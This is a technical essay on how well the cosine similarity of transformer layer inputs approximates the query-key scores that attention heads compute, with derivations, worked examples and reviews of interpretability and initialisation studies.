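# Cosine similarity of transformer inputs as a proxy for the query-key similarity that attention uses

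## What attention compares and what cosine similarity measures

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and revises those vectors layer by layer. Attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. How much one token contributes to another depends on a comparison of two vectors, the receiving token's query and the contributing token's key. The model computes queries and keys by multiplying the tokens' vectors by matrices learned in training.

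Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is older and simpler than the comparison attention makes. Researchers who want to know whether a model treats two tokens as related often compute it on the tokens' vectors before any query or key exists, and treat a high value as a sign that attention will link the two. Attention is sometimes used to justify cosine similarity instead. *Future of AI Models* (2025), a paper on model collapse (the decline of models that train on other models' output), measures how alike texts are by the cosine between their transformer embeddings. Its theoretical justification is that attention also compares vectors. But attention compares queries with keys, which are not the embeddings, so the way attention works is not evidence that cosine measures how alike two texts are. Cosine may still be a good measure of this, and the paper also cites its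 long record in that role.

### From a token to an attention weight

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient size for following the computation. According to Hugging Face, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

The model first looks up a token embedding for each token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. It then adds a vector for the token's position. Each layer adds its own results to this running vector. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step rescales the running vectors, and the rescaled vectors are the layer inputs. Below, $x$ is the layer input of the token that forms the query, and $y$ is the layer input of a token that forms a key.

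An attention layer consists of heads, units that work in parallel and independently of each other. Each head has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and in GPT-2 small each of these has 64 rows and 768 columns. The head multiplies the layer inputs by them:

$$q = W_Q x, \qquad k = W_K y.$$

The query and key therefore have only 64 numbers each. This length, the head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, is the model's width divided by its number of heads (768 / 12 = 64). The design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Its model had a width of 512 and eight heads, which also gives 64.

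The query-key score is the dot product of the two short vectors, divided by a constant:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{q^T k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_{\text{head}}$. With 64 components, a typical dot product would then have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ would reduce it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger values would push the softmax, which is the next step, into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls. The division doesn't change which of two keys scores higher.

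The softmax turns the scores that one query has with all its candidate keys into shares that add up to 1. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l)}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that predicts the next token, only the current token and those before it receive any weight, because a mask sets every later token's score to minus infinity. The head then uses the weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and passes the result on. The values aren't part of the comparison, so the rest of the argument can ignore them.

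### The dot product and the cosine

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It also has a geometric form, with $\theta$ for the angle between the vectors and $\lVert x \rVert$ for the length of $x$:

$$x^T y = \sum_i x_i y_i = \lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert \cos\theta.$$

Dividing the dot product of $x$ and $y$ by their two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). If $y$ becomes ten times as long, its dot product with $x$ grows tenfold, but the cosine does not change.

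Replacing the query-key score with the cosine similarity of the layer inputs thus changes two things. It discards vector length, which the head's dot product keeps, and it omits $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it compares the 768-dimensional inputs instead of their 64-dimensional projections. Using the plain dot product of the inputs would restore length. Omitting the matrices is the harder problem, and its effect is easiest to see when the two are combined into a single matrix.

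### One matrix in place of two

Writing out the query and the key inside the dot product gives

$$q^T k = (W_Q x)^T (W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T W_K \, y = x^T M y, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The score is then $x^T M y / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and $M$, the interaction matrix, contains everything the head contributes to the comparison. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this form standard in interpretability research, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. No one would run a model this way. In GPT-2 small, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have 49,152 entries each, and $M$, at 768 by 768, has 589,824. Its value is that it takes two layer inputs and returns their score with no query or key in between. (GPT-2 also adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues absorb these into the matrices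 by giving every input one extra coordinate that always equals 1.)

The notation here uses column vectors and matches that of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026). Papers that use row vectors, such as *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025), write the same matrix as $W_Q W_K^T$.

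In mathematical terms $x^T M y$ is a bilinear form: a function of two vectors that is linear in each of them while the other stays fixed. Doubling $y$ doubles the score, and the score of a sum of two keys' inputs is the sum of their scores. Coordinate by coordinate,

$$x^T M y = \sum_i \sum_j M_{ij} \, x_i \, y_j.$$

The ordinary dot product is also a bilinear form, but a very restricted one. It multiplies each coordinate of one vector only by the same coordinate of the other, and gives each product a weight of 1. $M$ can pair coordinate 5 of the query token with coordinate 300 of the key token and give the pair any weight, including a negative one. Because $M$ maps through a 64-dimensional space, its rank is at most 64, but training can produce nearly any matrix within that limit. Saponati and colleagues describe $M$ as an alternative metric on the space of inputs. However, they note in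 a remark to their proof that the form need not satisfy the axioms of an inner product, as the dot product does, so "similarity" is a loose term for what the head computes.

Since $x^T M y = (M^T x)^T y$, the head in effect replaces $x$ with a new vector of the same width, $M^T x$, and takes its dot product with every candidate $y$. McCormick's *Reframing Attention* calls this new vector a pattern and examines what some patterns resemble in BERT-base, an early Google language model. For the word "happy", in one head of the first layer, the vocabulary entries whose embeddings had the highest cosine with the pattern were "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people", none of which means anything like "happy". This is one hand-picked result, and it compares the pattern with bare token embeddings, whereas the layer itself receives vectors that include position. But it does take the cosine in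 the right place, between $M^T x$ and $y$, where the cosine equals the unscaled score divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

### What "input embedding" refers to

The phrase "input embedding" can mean either the token embedding from the lookup table or the input to a later layer, which is a vector of the same width. The proxy behaves differently for each. If the word "bank" appears in one sentence about rivers and another about loans, both occurrences have the same token embedding, so the cosine similarity between those embeddings is exactly 1. Their inputs to layer 8 will generally differ, because earlier layers have added information from the surrounding words.

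Papers use "embedding" both for the initial token vectors and for the vectors that later layers receive. Saponati and colleagues use "token embeddings" for the vectors that enter any attention layer. Elhage and colleagues note that people often call the running vectors "the embedding". They avoid the word because, in their view, a model often uses part of the space at one token to store information about other tokens, and calling the vector an embedding of that token hides this. They also found that in models with wide vectors, the token embeddings lie mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for what the layers add later.

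Only heads in the first layer work directly on token embeddings, and their attention scores usually depend on position too. Heads in later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have already changed. The cosine of two token embeddings can be computed from the lookup table alone, but it leaves out both the head's query and key matrices and the effects of all earlier layers. The cosine of two layer inputs leaves out only the matrices, but computing it requires running the model on a text. In GPT-2 small, two tokens in a text have one token-embedding cosine and twelve layer-input cosines, one for each layer, so a claim about "embedding similarity" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these was measured.

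### What a stand-in for the score has to do

For a single query, it is reasonable to expect the input cosine to rank the keys in the same order as the attention head does, but not to reproduce the head's scores, which can fall outside the cosine's range of −1 to 1. If the cosine ranks the keys correctly, it also ranks the attention weights correctly, because the softmax preserves order within a query, as Saponati and colleagues prove. It still does not give the sizes of the weights. Scores of 1 and 2 split the attention between two keys at roughly 27 to 73, while scores of 1 and 10 give the second key practically all of it, although the ranking is the same.

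Restricting the comparison to one query matters because adding 5 to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. A score of 3 can therefore mean a large share of attention for one query and a negligible share for another. Elhage and colleagues point out that query-key values are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. Rank correlation is the natural measure here, and *AttentionViz* (2023), a paper about a visualisation tool, applied it head by head to a related proxy, the cosine distance between queries and keys after projection. The correlation answers the present question best when keys are ranked separately for each query, because differences between queries can raise or lower it when pairs from many queries are pooled.

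Two inputs to a given layer have one cosine similarity, but each of the layer's twelve heads in GPT-2 small has its own $M$ and so its own score for the pair. If two heads rank the same keys differently, the cosine ranking cannot match both. Vaswani and colleagues saw in their attention maps that individual heads learn different tasks. Whether input cosine tracks attention is therefore a question about a particular head, or about a stated average over heads.

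How much an error matters depends on what the proxy is used for. Researchers use input similarity to predict attention scores, for instance to guess which earlier tokens a head will weight most heavily without computing its queries and keys. A proxy that is right most of the time may be good enough for this purpose, provided someone has measured how often it is right.

People also use cosine similarity to explain attention. Lee and colleagues open by asking, "why did the model attend to this token?" One possible answer is "because the two tokens have similar vectors," but ranking tokens correctly by cosine similarity doesn't show that this is the reason. Two words may have a high cosine because both name animals, while the attention head gives the pair a high score because both are plural.

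Cosine similarity is also used to choose test stimuli. To find out what a head responds to, an experimenter picks some token pairs with high cosine similarity and some with low, then compares their attention scores. If the head's matrices discard whatever makes the high-cosine pairs similar, the scores will not differ. The experimenter may then conclude that the head does not respond to content, when it responds to a different kind of content. I consider this the most serious mistake because nothing in the data would reveal it.

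### A case where the order reverses

Two dimensions are enough to make the ranking come out backwards. Let the query token have the layer input $x = (1, 0)$, and let there be two candidate keys, with layer inputs $y = (0.9, 0.436)$ and $z = (0, 1)$. All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding, so length cannot be the cause of anything that follows. Let the head have

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

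The head dimension and the scaling constant are both 1. The query is the first coordinate of the query token's input, which is 1. The key is the second coordinate of the key token's input: 0.436 for $y$ and 1 for $z$.

| Key token | Input cosine with $x$ | Query-key score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.36 |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |

The input cosine between $x$ and $y$ is close to 1 and the cosine between $x$ and $z$ is 0, yet the head gives $z$ almost two thirds of the attention. Any key of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees from $x$, on the same side as $z$, has cosine $\cos\theta$ and score $\sin\theta$. As $\theta$ grows, the cosine falls and the score rises, so the two measures rank these keys in exactly opposite orders. This happens because the pattern vector $M^T x$ is $(0, 1)$, which is $z$ itself, so the head scores each key by its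 dot product with $z$.

The matrix is made up, so it shows only that a reversal is possible. But training can also produce heads that match inputs whose raw directions are unrelated. Lee and colleagues trained single heads on an artificial task in which a "selector" vector had to pick out the one matching item among 16. The selector and its match carried the same hidden values, but these were encoded with one set of random matrices in the selector and another in the items. Averaged over draws of those matrices, the dot product between a selector and its match is zero. The heads still reached 99% accuracy in most settings, and about 85% in the hardest, where the hidden values were continuous and the head dimension was only 8. They had learned a $W_Q$ and a $W_K$ that align the two encodings, which match only after that projection.

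## When the two similarities agree

### The exact case

In the heads that Lee and colleagues trained, the raw directions of two inputs gave no clue to whether the head would match them. At the other extreme is a head that ranks keys exactly as the input cosine does. This happens when the interaction matrix is a positive multiple of the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and the layer inputs of all the keys have the same length. With $M = \alpha I$ and $\alpha > 0$, the score is

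$$s(x, y) = \frac{x^T (\alpha I)\, y}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{\alpha \lVert x \rVert \lVert y \rVert}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \cos\theta.$$

For one query, the fraction in front of the cosine is the same for every key, so ranking the keys by score gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. The query's length doesn't change this order, but it does affect how unequal the attention weights are. GPT-2's normalisation step gives its vectors a length of $\sqrt{768}$ before learned gains rescale them. With inputs of that length and $\alpha = 0.1$, the fraction is 9.6. A key at cosine 0.8 then gets about 830 times the weight of a key at cosine 0.1, while a key at 0.15 gets only 1.6 times the weight of one at 0.10.

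A negative $\alpha$ reverses the order exactly. If the keys differ in length, a long key can score higher than a shorter one that is closer to the query in direction.

No head in GPT-2 small can have $M = \alpha I$ over the whole space, because $M$ has rank at most 64 and the identity matrix has rank 768. But if all layer inputs lie in some subspace, it is enough that $x^T M y = \alpha\, x^T y$ for every $x$ and $y$ in that subspace, which can have up to 64 dimensions. This holds, for example, when queries and keys use the same matrix, its rows are orthogonal and of equal length, and the data lie in the span of those rows.

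This condition is also necessary if the two similarities are to agree for every possible query and key in the subspace. The head ranks keys of equal length by how closely they point along the part of $M^T x$ that lies in the subspace, while the cosine ranks them by how closely they point along $x$. The two rankings match for all keys only if these vectors have the same direction. A linear map that preserves the direction of every vector must stretch them all by the same factor, so it is a multiple of the identity. But a text contains only finitely many tokens, so the two rankings can still match after a small departure from the condition if the tokens' cosines are far enough apart.

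### Random weights

The required gap between the cosines depends on the matrix, and random matrices are the easiest case to work out. Suppose that the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d_{\text{head}}$, and that two fixed inputs of length 1 have cosine $c$. The results below are derived from these assumptions, not measured on any model, and the means and variances are over draws of the matrices.

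Let the head first use one random matrix for both purposes, so that $W_Q = W_K$. Component $i$ of the query is the dot product of a random row with $x$, and component $i$ of the key is the dot product of the same row with $y$. Each component has variance $1/d_{\text{head}}$, and the two have covariance $c/d_{\text{head}}$. The product of two zero-mean normal variables has a mean equal to their covariance and a variance equal to the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance. Adding up $d_{\text{head}}$ independent products of this kind gives

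$$\text{mean}(q^T k) = c, \qquad \text{variance}(q^T k) = \frac{1 + c^2}{d_{\text{head}}}.$$

On average, the unscaled score equals the input cosine. Random projection, a standard method of compressing vectors while roughly preserving the angles between them, relies on the same fact. With 64 components, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.125 for small $c$ and 0.16 for $c = 0.8$. Two keys with cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 will almost always keep their order. If the cosines are instead 0.15 and 0.10, and the keys have nothing else in common, the difference between their scores has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the key with the higher cosine gets the higher score in only about 61% of draws.

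Ordinary initialisation draws the two matrices separately. The components of the query and the key are then independent of each other whatever the inputs are, and

$$\text{mean}(q^T k) = 0, \qquad \text{variance}(q^T k) = \frac{1}{d_{\text{head}}}.$$

Neither expression depends on the cosine. Even a token paired with itself has an expected score of zero. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, a theoretical study of attention with random weights, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in passing that the product of separately drawn query and key matrices has mean zero. A freshly initialised transformer therefore has no built-in tendency to attend to similar tokens, and any such tendency its heads later show comes from training.

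### Correlation over many inputs

These results describe one pair of inputs and many random heads. An interpretability study usually has one head and many pairs, and for that case the useful quantity is the correlation, over pairs, between the head's score and the dot product of the inputs. It has a simple form if $x$ and $y$ are independent of each other, have mean zero and are isotropic, which means that they vary equally in all directions and have the identity matrix as their covariance. Averaging over $y$ first, and then over $x$, gives

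$$E\big[(x^T M y)(x^T y)\big] = E\big[x^T M x\big] = \operatorname{tr}(M),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The same steps show that the score has variance $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$, the sum of all the squared entries of $M$, and that the dot product has variance $d$, the width of the model. (The score's constant divisor cancels out of a correlation.) The result is

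$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{\lVert M \rVert_F \sqrt{d}}.$$

If all inputs have the same length, the dot product is a constant times the cosine, so $\rho$ is also the correlation with the input cosine.

The limited rank of $M$ puts a ceiling on $\rho$. The trace of a matrix is at most the sum of its singular values, the strengths with which it acts along its separate directions. $M$ has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ of these above zero, and for a fixed sum of squares their sum is largest when they are all equal. Hence $\operatorname{tr}(M) \le \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\, \lVert M \rVert_F$, and

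$$\rho \le \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d}}.$$

For GPT-2 small, this ceiling is $\sqrt{64/768}$, or 0.29. When the head dimension is the model dimension divided by the number of heads, as is usual, the ceiling is one over the square root of the number of heads, which is 0.58 for a layer with three heads and 0.10 for a layer with 96. A head reaches the ceiling when $M$ is a positive multiple of a projection onto $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so that the identity condition holds on as many directions as possible. Even then, the input dot product would account for only a twelfth of the variance in GPT-2 small's scores.

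One shared random matrix does almost as well, with a correlation of about 0.28. The maximum correlation is low mainly because isotropic inputs vary so little in similarity. Their cosines in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.036, while the projection adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.125.

The ceiling applies to pairs pooled over all queries. For a single query with isotropic keys, the correlation between the two similarities over keys is the cosine between $x$ and the pattern vector $M^T x$, which can reach 1 if the query lies entirely within the directions the head reads. So the two similarities may agree closely for some queries in a head but not for most.

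Layer inputs in real models are far from isotropic. If they still have mean zero and are independent, but have a covariance matrix $S$, the same derivation gives

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M S^2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(M S M^T S)\, \operatorname{tr}(S^2)}}.$$

The covariance enters twice because a direction contributes to a dot product through both vectors, so a direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much. Suppose that 20 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 748 have a variance of 1. The 20 directions hold only about a fifth of the total variance, but a head that projects onto them and 44 of the others has a correlation of 0.86, three times the isotropic bound of 0.29. A head that projects onto 64 directions outside the 20 has a correlation of 0.15. When real data has a few dominant directions, the input cosine can therefore be a much better proxy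 than the isotropic bound suggests, if the head projects onto those directions and weights them equally.

Dominant directions also make chance agreement more likely. If the inputs are isotropic and the matrices are drawn separately at random, $\rho$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/d$, or 0.0013 in GPT-2 small. If the inputs filled only 20 dimensions evenly, the standard deviation would be about 0.05. If they all lay along a single direction, $\rho$ would be 1 or −1, depending on the sign of one random number. A high correlation in one head is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, unless the same test on random matrices gives lower values. Real inputs also violate the remaining assumptions, because a model's vectors tend to share a common direction and tokens from one text are not independent.

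### The diagonal in trained models

In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) examined whether training pushes $M$ towards the identity in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They plotted $M$ for heads from all 12 layers of ViT-Tiny, a small model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In many heads the diagonal was noticeably positive, but it faded with depth. Models of other sizes showed much the same pattern. Trockman and Kolter suggest that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may be roughly the same random matrix, which is the shared case above.

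A positive diagonal makes the trace positive, so $\rho$ is also positive for isotropic inputs. But $\rho$ can be small even when the diagonal stands out in a plot. If every diagonal entry equals $b$ and the other entries have a typical size of $s$, then $\rho$ is about $b / \sqrt{b^2 + d s^2}$. In the shared random matrix with 64 rows, $b$ is eight times $s$, so the diagonal is easy to see, but $\rho$ in 768 dimensions is only 0.28 because each row has 767 off-diagonal entries. The plots, which show a 64-by-64 corner of each matrix, establish the sign of the effect in many heads but not its size.

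The amount of training data seems to matter. When Trockman and Kolter trained a ViT-Tiny from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, the diagonals were much less prominent. The positive diagonal therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

They found a less clear pattern in language models, and the diagonal was often negative in GPT-2. On isotropic inputs, a head with a negative diagonal gives lower scores to keys with a higher input cosine, so the proxy would tend to rank them backwards. Fu and colleagues plotted the same product for four layers of BERT-base and concluded that trained matrices are often closer to the identity than to a random matrix with mean zero. Their plots don't show whether the diagonal is positive, because they used absolute values and a strongly negative diagonal would have looked the same. They also showed only a 32-by-32 corner, about 0.2%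 of the entries.

Later work on vision models supports the idea that the agreement fades with depth. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues) analysed the singular modes of $M$ and found that early layers in many vision transformers attend more to similar tokens, while late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. The trend was clearest in models that had learned to classify images. Averaging over all layers would hide this trend, and testing only the first few layers would make the proxy look better than it is.

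An experiment on language models casts doubt on the idea that training favours $W_Q = W_K$. Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, trained small GPT-style models on text split into characters and varied only how the query and key matrices were initialized. When $W_K$ began as an exact copy of $W_Q$, the alignment between them, measured as a cosine between the two matrices, fell from 1.0 to 0.45 over training. When the matrices were drawn independently, it rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The final validation losses were 1.191 and 1.197, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the eight-layer models, the alignments ended further apart, at 0.50 and 0.18.

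The trace of $M$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so an ordinary cosine between the two matrices would have the same sign as the trace. The cosine reported here may instead be an average of absolute values, because it starts at 0.05. That is the average absolute cosine between random vectors of 256 entries, the width of these models, whereas a signed average would start near zero. The rise to 0.19 may therefore reflect a diagonal that grew positive in some places and negative in others. Either way, models with very different matrices predicted text about equally well, so at least at this size (4 to 8 million parameters), a language model does not need heads that favor similar inputs across the whole input vector.

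### Starting a model near the identity

Trockman and Kolter also tested whether the pattern is useful by building it into models before training, a method they call mimetic initialisation. They set

$$M \approx \alpha Z + \beta I,$$

where the entries of $Z$ are random with variance $1/d$. They then took the singular value decomposition of the right-hand side, kept the $d_{\text{head}}$ strongest modes, and divided each mode's strength equally between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Copying one random matrix into both places would have been simpler, but it fixes the ratio of diagonal to noise, and they wanted to choose it. For vision models they used $\alpha = \beta = 0.7$. They also gave the product of the value and output matrices a negative diagonal, which plays no part in the comparison between tokens but does affect the results.

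On CIFAR-10 the full method raised the accuracy of most models by three to six percentage points. The published ablation, in which they left out parts of the method, has these entries:

| Initialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.38% |
| Query-key part only | 89.17% |
| Value-output part only | 87.23% |
| Neither part, sinusoidal position vectors only | 87.39% |

By these labels, leaving out the query-key part lowers accuracy by 4.15 points, and the value-output part alone gives no improvement. But the paper's text reverses the two, reporting a loss of nearly 2 points without the query-key part and about 3.5 without the value-output part. Either the table or the text must have them swapped. (The main results contain another slip, a gain of 4.63 printed beside two accuracies that differ by 3.83.) If the text is right, 87.23% belongs to the model with only the query-key part,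 and starting $M$ near the identity does not help on its own. In both versions, the two parts work better together than either does alone. The 87.23% is therefore weak support for the claim that the near-identity $M$ is what matters.

The gain may come from attention to nearby patches and owe little to any comparison of what the patches contain. Trockman and Kolter calculate that their $M$ makes the expected scores proportional to $dI + PP^T$, where the rows of $P$ are the position vectors. Sinusoidal position vectors are similar for neighbouring patches, so each patch starts out attending to itself and to patches near it in the image. With random position vectors instead, the full method reached only 88.70%. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) builds a local pattern directly into the initial attention maps. These maps imitate convolution filters with a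 single non-zero entry, so each patch attends to one position at a fixed offset.

In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared mimetic initialisation with copying the query, key and value matrices of a pretrained softmax model. They used vision transformers with linear attention, which drops the softmax to reduce computation. Mimetic initialisation consistently did better, and copying was often no better than a random start. Starting near the identity can thus help even without the softmax. However, this result is about what helps training, and a useful starting point need not resemble the trained head.

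The gains were small in language models. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, mimetic initialisation lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.87 to 28.21. Trockman and Kolter chose $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$ for these models in a small search, although the diagonal in trained GPT-2 is often negative. Their method only allows values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the search could not test a negative diagonal.

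Fu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why an identity component might help with some tasks. In their model, the query-key matrices stay frozen at random values, only the value weights are trained, and a simpler function replaces the softmax. They compared mean-zero random matrices with the same kind of matrices plus the identity. For a target that depends on the $p$-th power of the dot product between query and key inputs, their bound on the number of samples grows as the $p$-th power of the input dimension when the mean is zero. With the identity added, the bound does not depend on the dimension. In simulations with 16-dimensional inputs and 1,000 heads, the identity version was better at learning a target that involved the cube of the dot product, while the zero-mean version did better on two targets that did not involve the query. An identity component therefore helps when the task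 is to compare raw inputs and can hurt on other tasks.

### Heads that match a token to itself

Some trained heads attend mostly to the query token's own position. These heads seem to be the clearest case of agreement, because a layer input has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with itself and no other token's input can have a higher one.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found one such head in GPT-2 small. They were measuring how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspaces later heads read from. Head 7 in layer 4 (L4H7, counting from zero) was a hub, with large overlaps with many earlier and later heads. They suspected that it passes on each token's own information, and its attention pattern was indeed close to diagonal. They call it an Identity Head, a term from earlier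 work. Several heads in the first layers also scored high on the same measure, with L0H3 the highest. Vision models have similar heads. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes a first-layer head in which every patch attends strongly to itself.

A diagonal attention pattern shows only that the two similarities agree on the top-ranked key. If the query's own position takes nearly all the weight, the order of the remaining keys has almost no effect on the output and may be unrelated to their cosines. A head can also produce the pattern by matching position vectors, regardless of the tokens at those positions. An "Identity Head" therefore need not have an $M$ close to the identity matrix, and the pattern is of little use for predicting which *other* token a head will attend to.

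Duplicate-token heads attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John bought milk", such a head attends from the second "John" to the first. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the scoring, they replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest score. L0H1 was also among their top ten Identity Heads, so a head can have both roles.

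For these heads it matters which cosine the researcher computes. The token-embedding cosine between the two occurrences of "John" is 1, which correctly identifies the first as the match among the earlier tokens. Their layer-input cosine is below 1 even in the first layer, because their position vectors differ. The second "John" has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the layer-input cosine ranks the current position above the earlier copy. A head that gives more weight to the earlier copy reverses that order. It has to respond to the token's identity and discount, or even penalise, a match in position, which a positive multiple of the identity matrix can't do.

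### Retrieving the most similar token

Finding the most similar token other than the query token itself is harder still. In *Sparse attention 3*, a blog post from January 2026, Liu tried to train a minimal model to do this, with an embedding, a single attention layer, an output step and no position vectors. Each token stands for a number, and the model has to output the earlier token whose number is closest to the current one. If the sequence is 1, 5, 10, 6, the current number is 6 and the right answer is 5.

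With three tokens of context and two-dimensional embeddings, the model learned the task poorly. Its perplexity settled near half the vocabulary size, or somewhat lower for small vocabularies. The learned embeddings placed close numbers near each other, so the similarity was available for attention to use. Performance improved as the embeddings got wider.

Liu suggests that the model was in effect guessing at random among the earlier tokens, but this can't fully explain a perplexity near half the vocabulary size. A model that divided its prediction evenly between two earlier tokens would have a perplexity of 2, however large the vocabulary. This model couldn't even reproduce the earlier tokens. Some of the failure may therefore lie in the output step, which has to identify one token from a vector of two numbers. The experiment does not separate this from a failure in comparing queries and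 keys.

However, if $M$ were a positive multiple of the identity and all input vectors had the same length, the current token would get the highest score, and it is not the answer. Without position vectors, the model has no easy way to exclude it. The task requires a head that prefers similar tokens to dissimilar ones but does not score the most similar token highest, whereas a ranking by input cosine always puts that token first.

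Liu blames the dot product and proposes comparing queries and keys by the distance between them. Expanding the squared distance shows what would change:

$$-\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = 2\, q^T k - \lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert k \rVert^2.$$

Ranking keys by distance instead of dot product only adds a penalty for long keys, because $\lVert q \rVert^2$ is the same for all of a query's keys. The penalty would help if the model had placed its numbers along a straight line from the origin, where a larger number always has a larger dot product with the query than a number closer to the query. If the projected keys have equal length, distance and dot product rank them identically, and the current token would still tend to interfere.

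## Each head reads only some directions

A head can use only the information that its query and key projections preserve, whether it compares queries and keys by dot product or by distance. In GPT-2 small, $W_K$ maps a 768-dimensional input to a 64-dimensional key, so it maps at least 704 independent directions to zero. Adding a vector along any of these directions to a key token's layer input doesn't change the key or any of the head's scores. $W_Q$ also maps at least 704 independent directions in the query token's input to zero, not necessarily the same ones. The cosine similarity of the inputs, however, depends on all 768 dimensions of both.

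A four-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $W_Q = W_K = (0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 1)$, so the query and the key are each the last coordinate of an input. Let the query token have the layer input $x = (10, 0, 0, 1)$.

| Key token | Input cosine with $x$ | Query-key score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = (10, 0, 0, -1)$ | 0.98 | −1 | 0.12 |
| $z = (0, 10, 0, 1)$ | 0.01 | +1 | 0.88 |

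All three inputs have the same length. Unlike the made-up head earlier, which matched one coordinate of the query token with a different coordinate of the key token, this head compares the same coordinate in both. It gives higher scores to tokens that agree with the query token, but only in the last coordinate, which holds about 1% of each input's squared length.

That percentage matters in general. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ read the same subspace, and a fraction $f$ of each input's squared length lies in it. Then

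$$\cos\theta = f \, c_{\text{read}} + (1 - f)\, c_{\text{unread}},$$

where $c_{\text{read}}$ is the cosine between the parts of the two inputs inside the subspace and $c_{\text{unread}}$ the cosine between the parts outside it. If the inputs spread their length evenly over GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, $f$ is 1/12. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement in everything the head reads then moves the input cosine by only 0.17, and the remaining variation comes from directions that have no effect on the score. Real inputs are uneven, so $f$ can be much larger or smaller for a particular head.

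A direction that one head ignores may matter to another. The twelve heads of a layer have 12 × 64 = 768 key dimensions in total, enough to cover the whole input space once. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, but this does not increase the number of directions a single head can read. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention* that the rotation acts after the projection, so a direction that the projection has removed stays removed at every distance between query and key.

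In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020), Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues traced the rank limit to the usual practice of making heads smaller as their number grows. They proposed setting the head dimension to the length of the input sequence instead, because a text of $n$ tokens has an $n \times n$ table of scores, and a head whose dimension is below $n$ cannot produce every such table.

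*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 proof by Amsel and colleagues that an attention layer cannot find the nearest neighbour of a point on a sphere, even approximately, unless the head dimension is about as large as the dimension of the points. On a sphere the nearest neighbour is the point with the highest cosine similarity, so the proxy assumes something that a layer with a much smaller head dimension cannot do.

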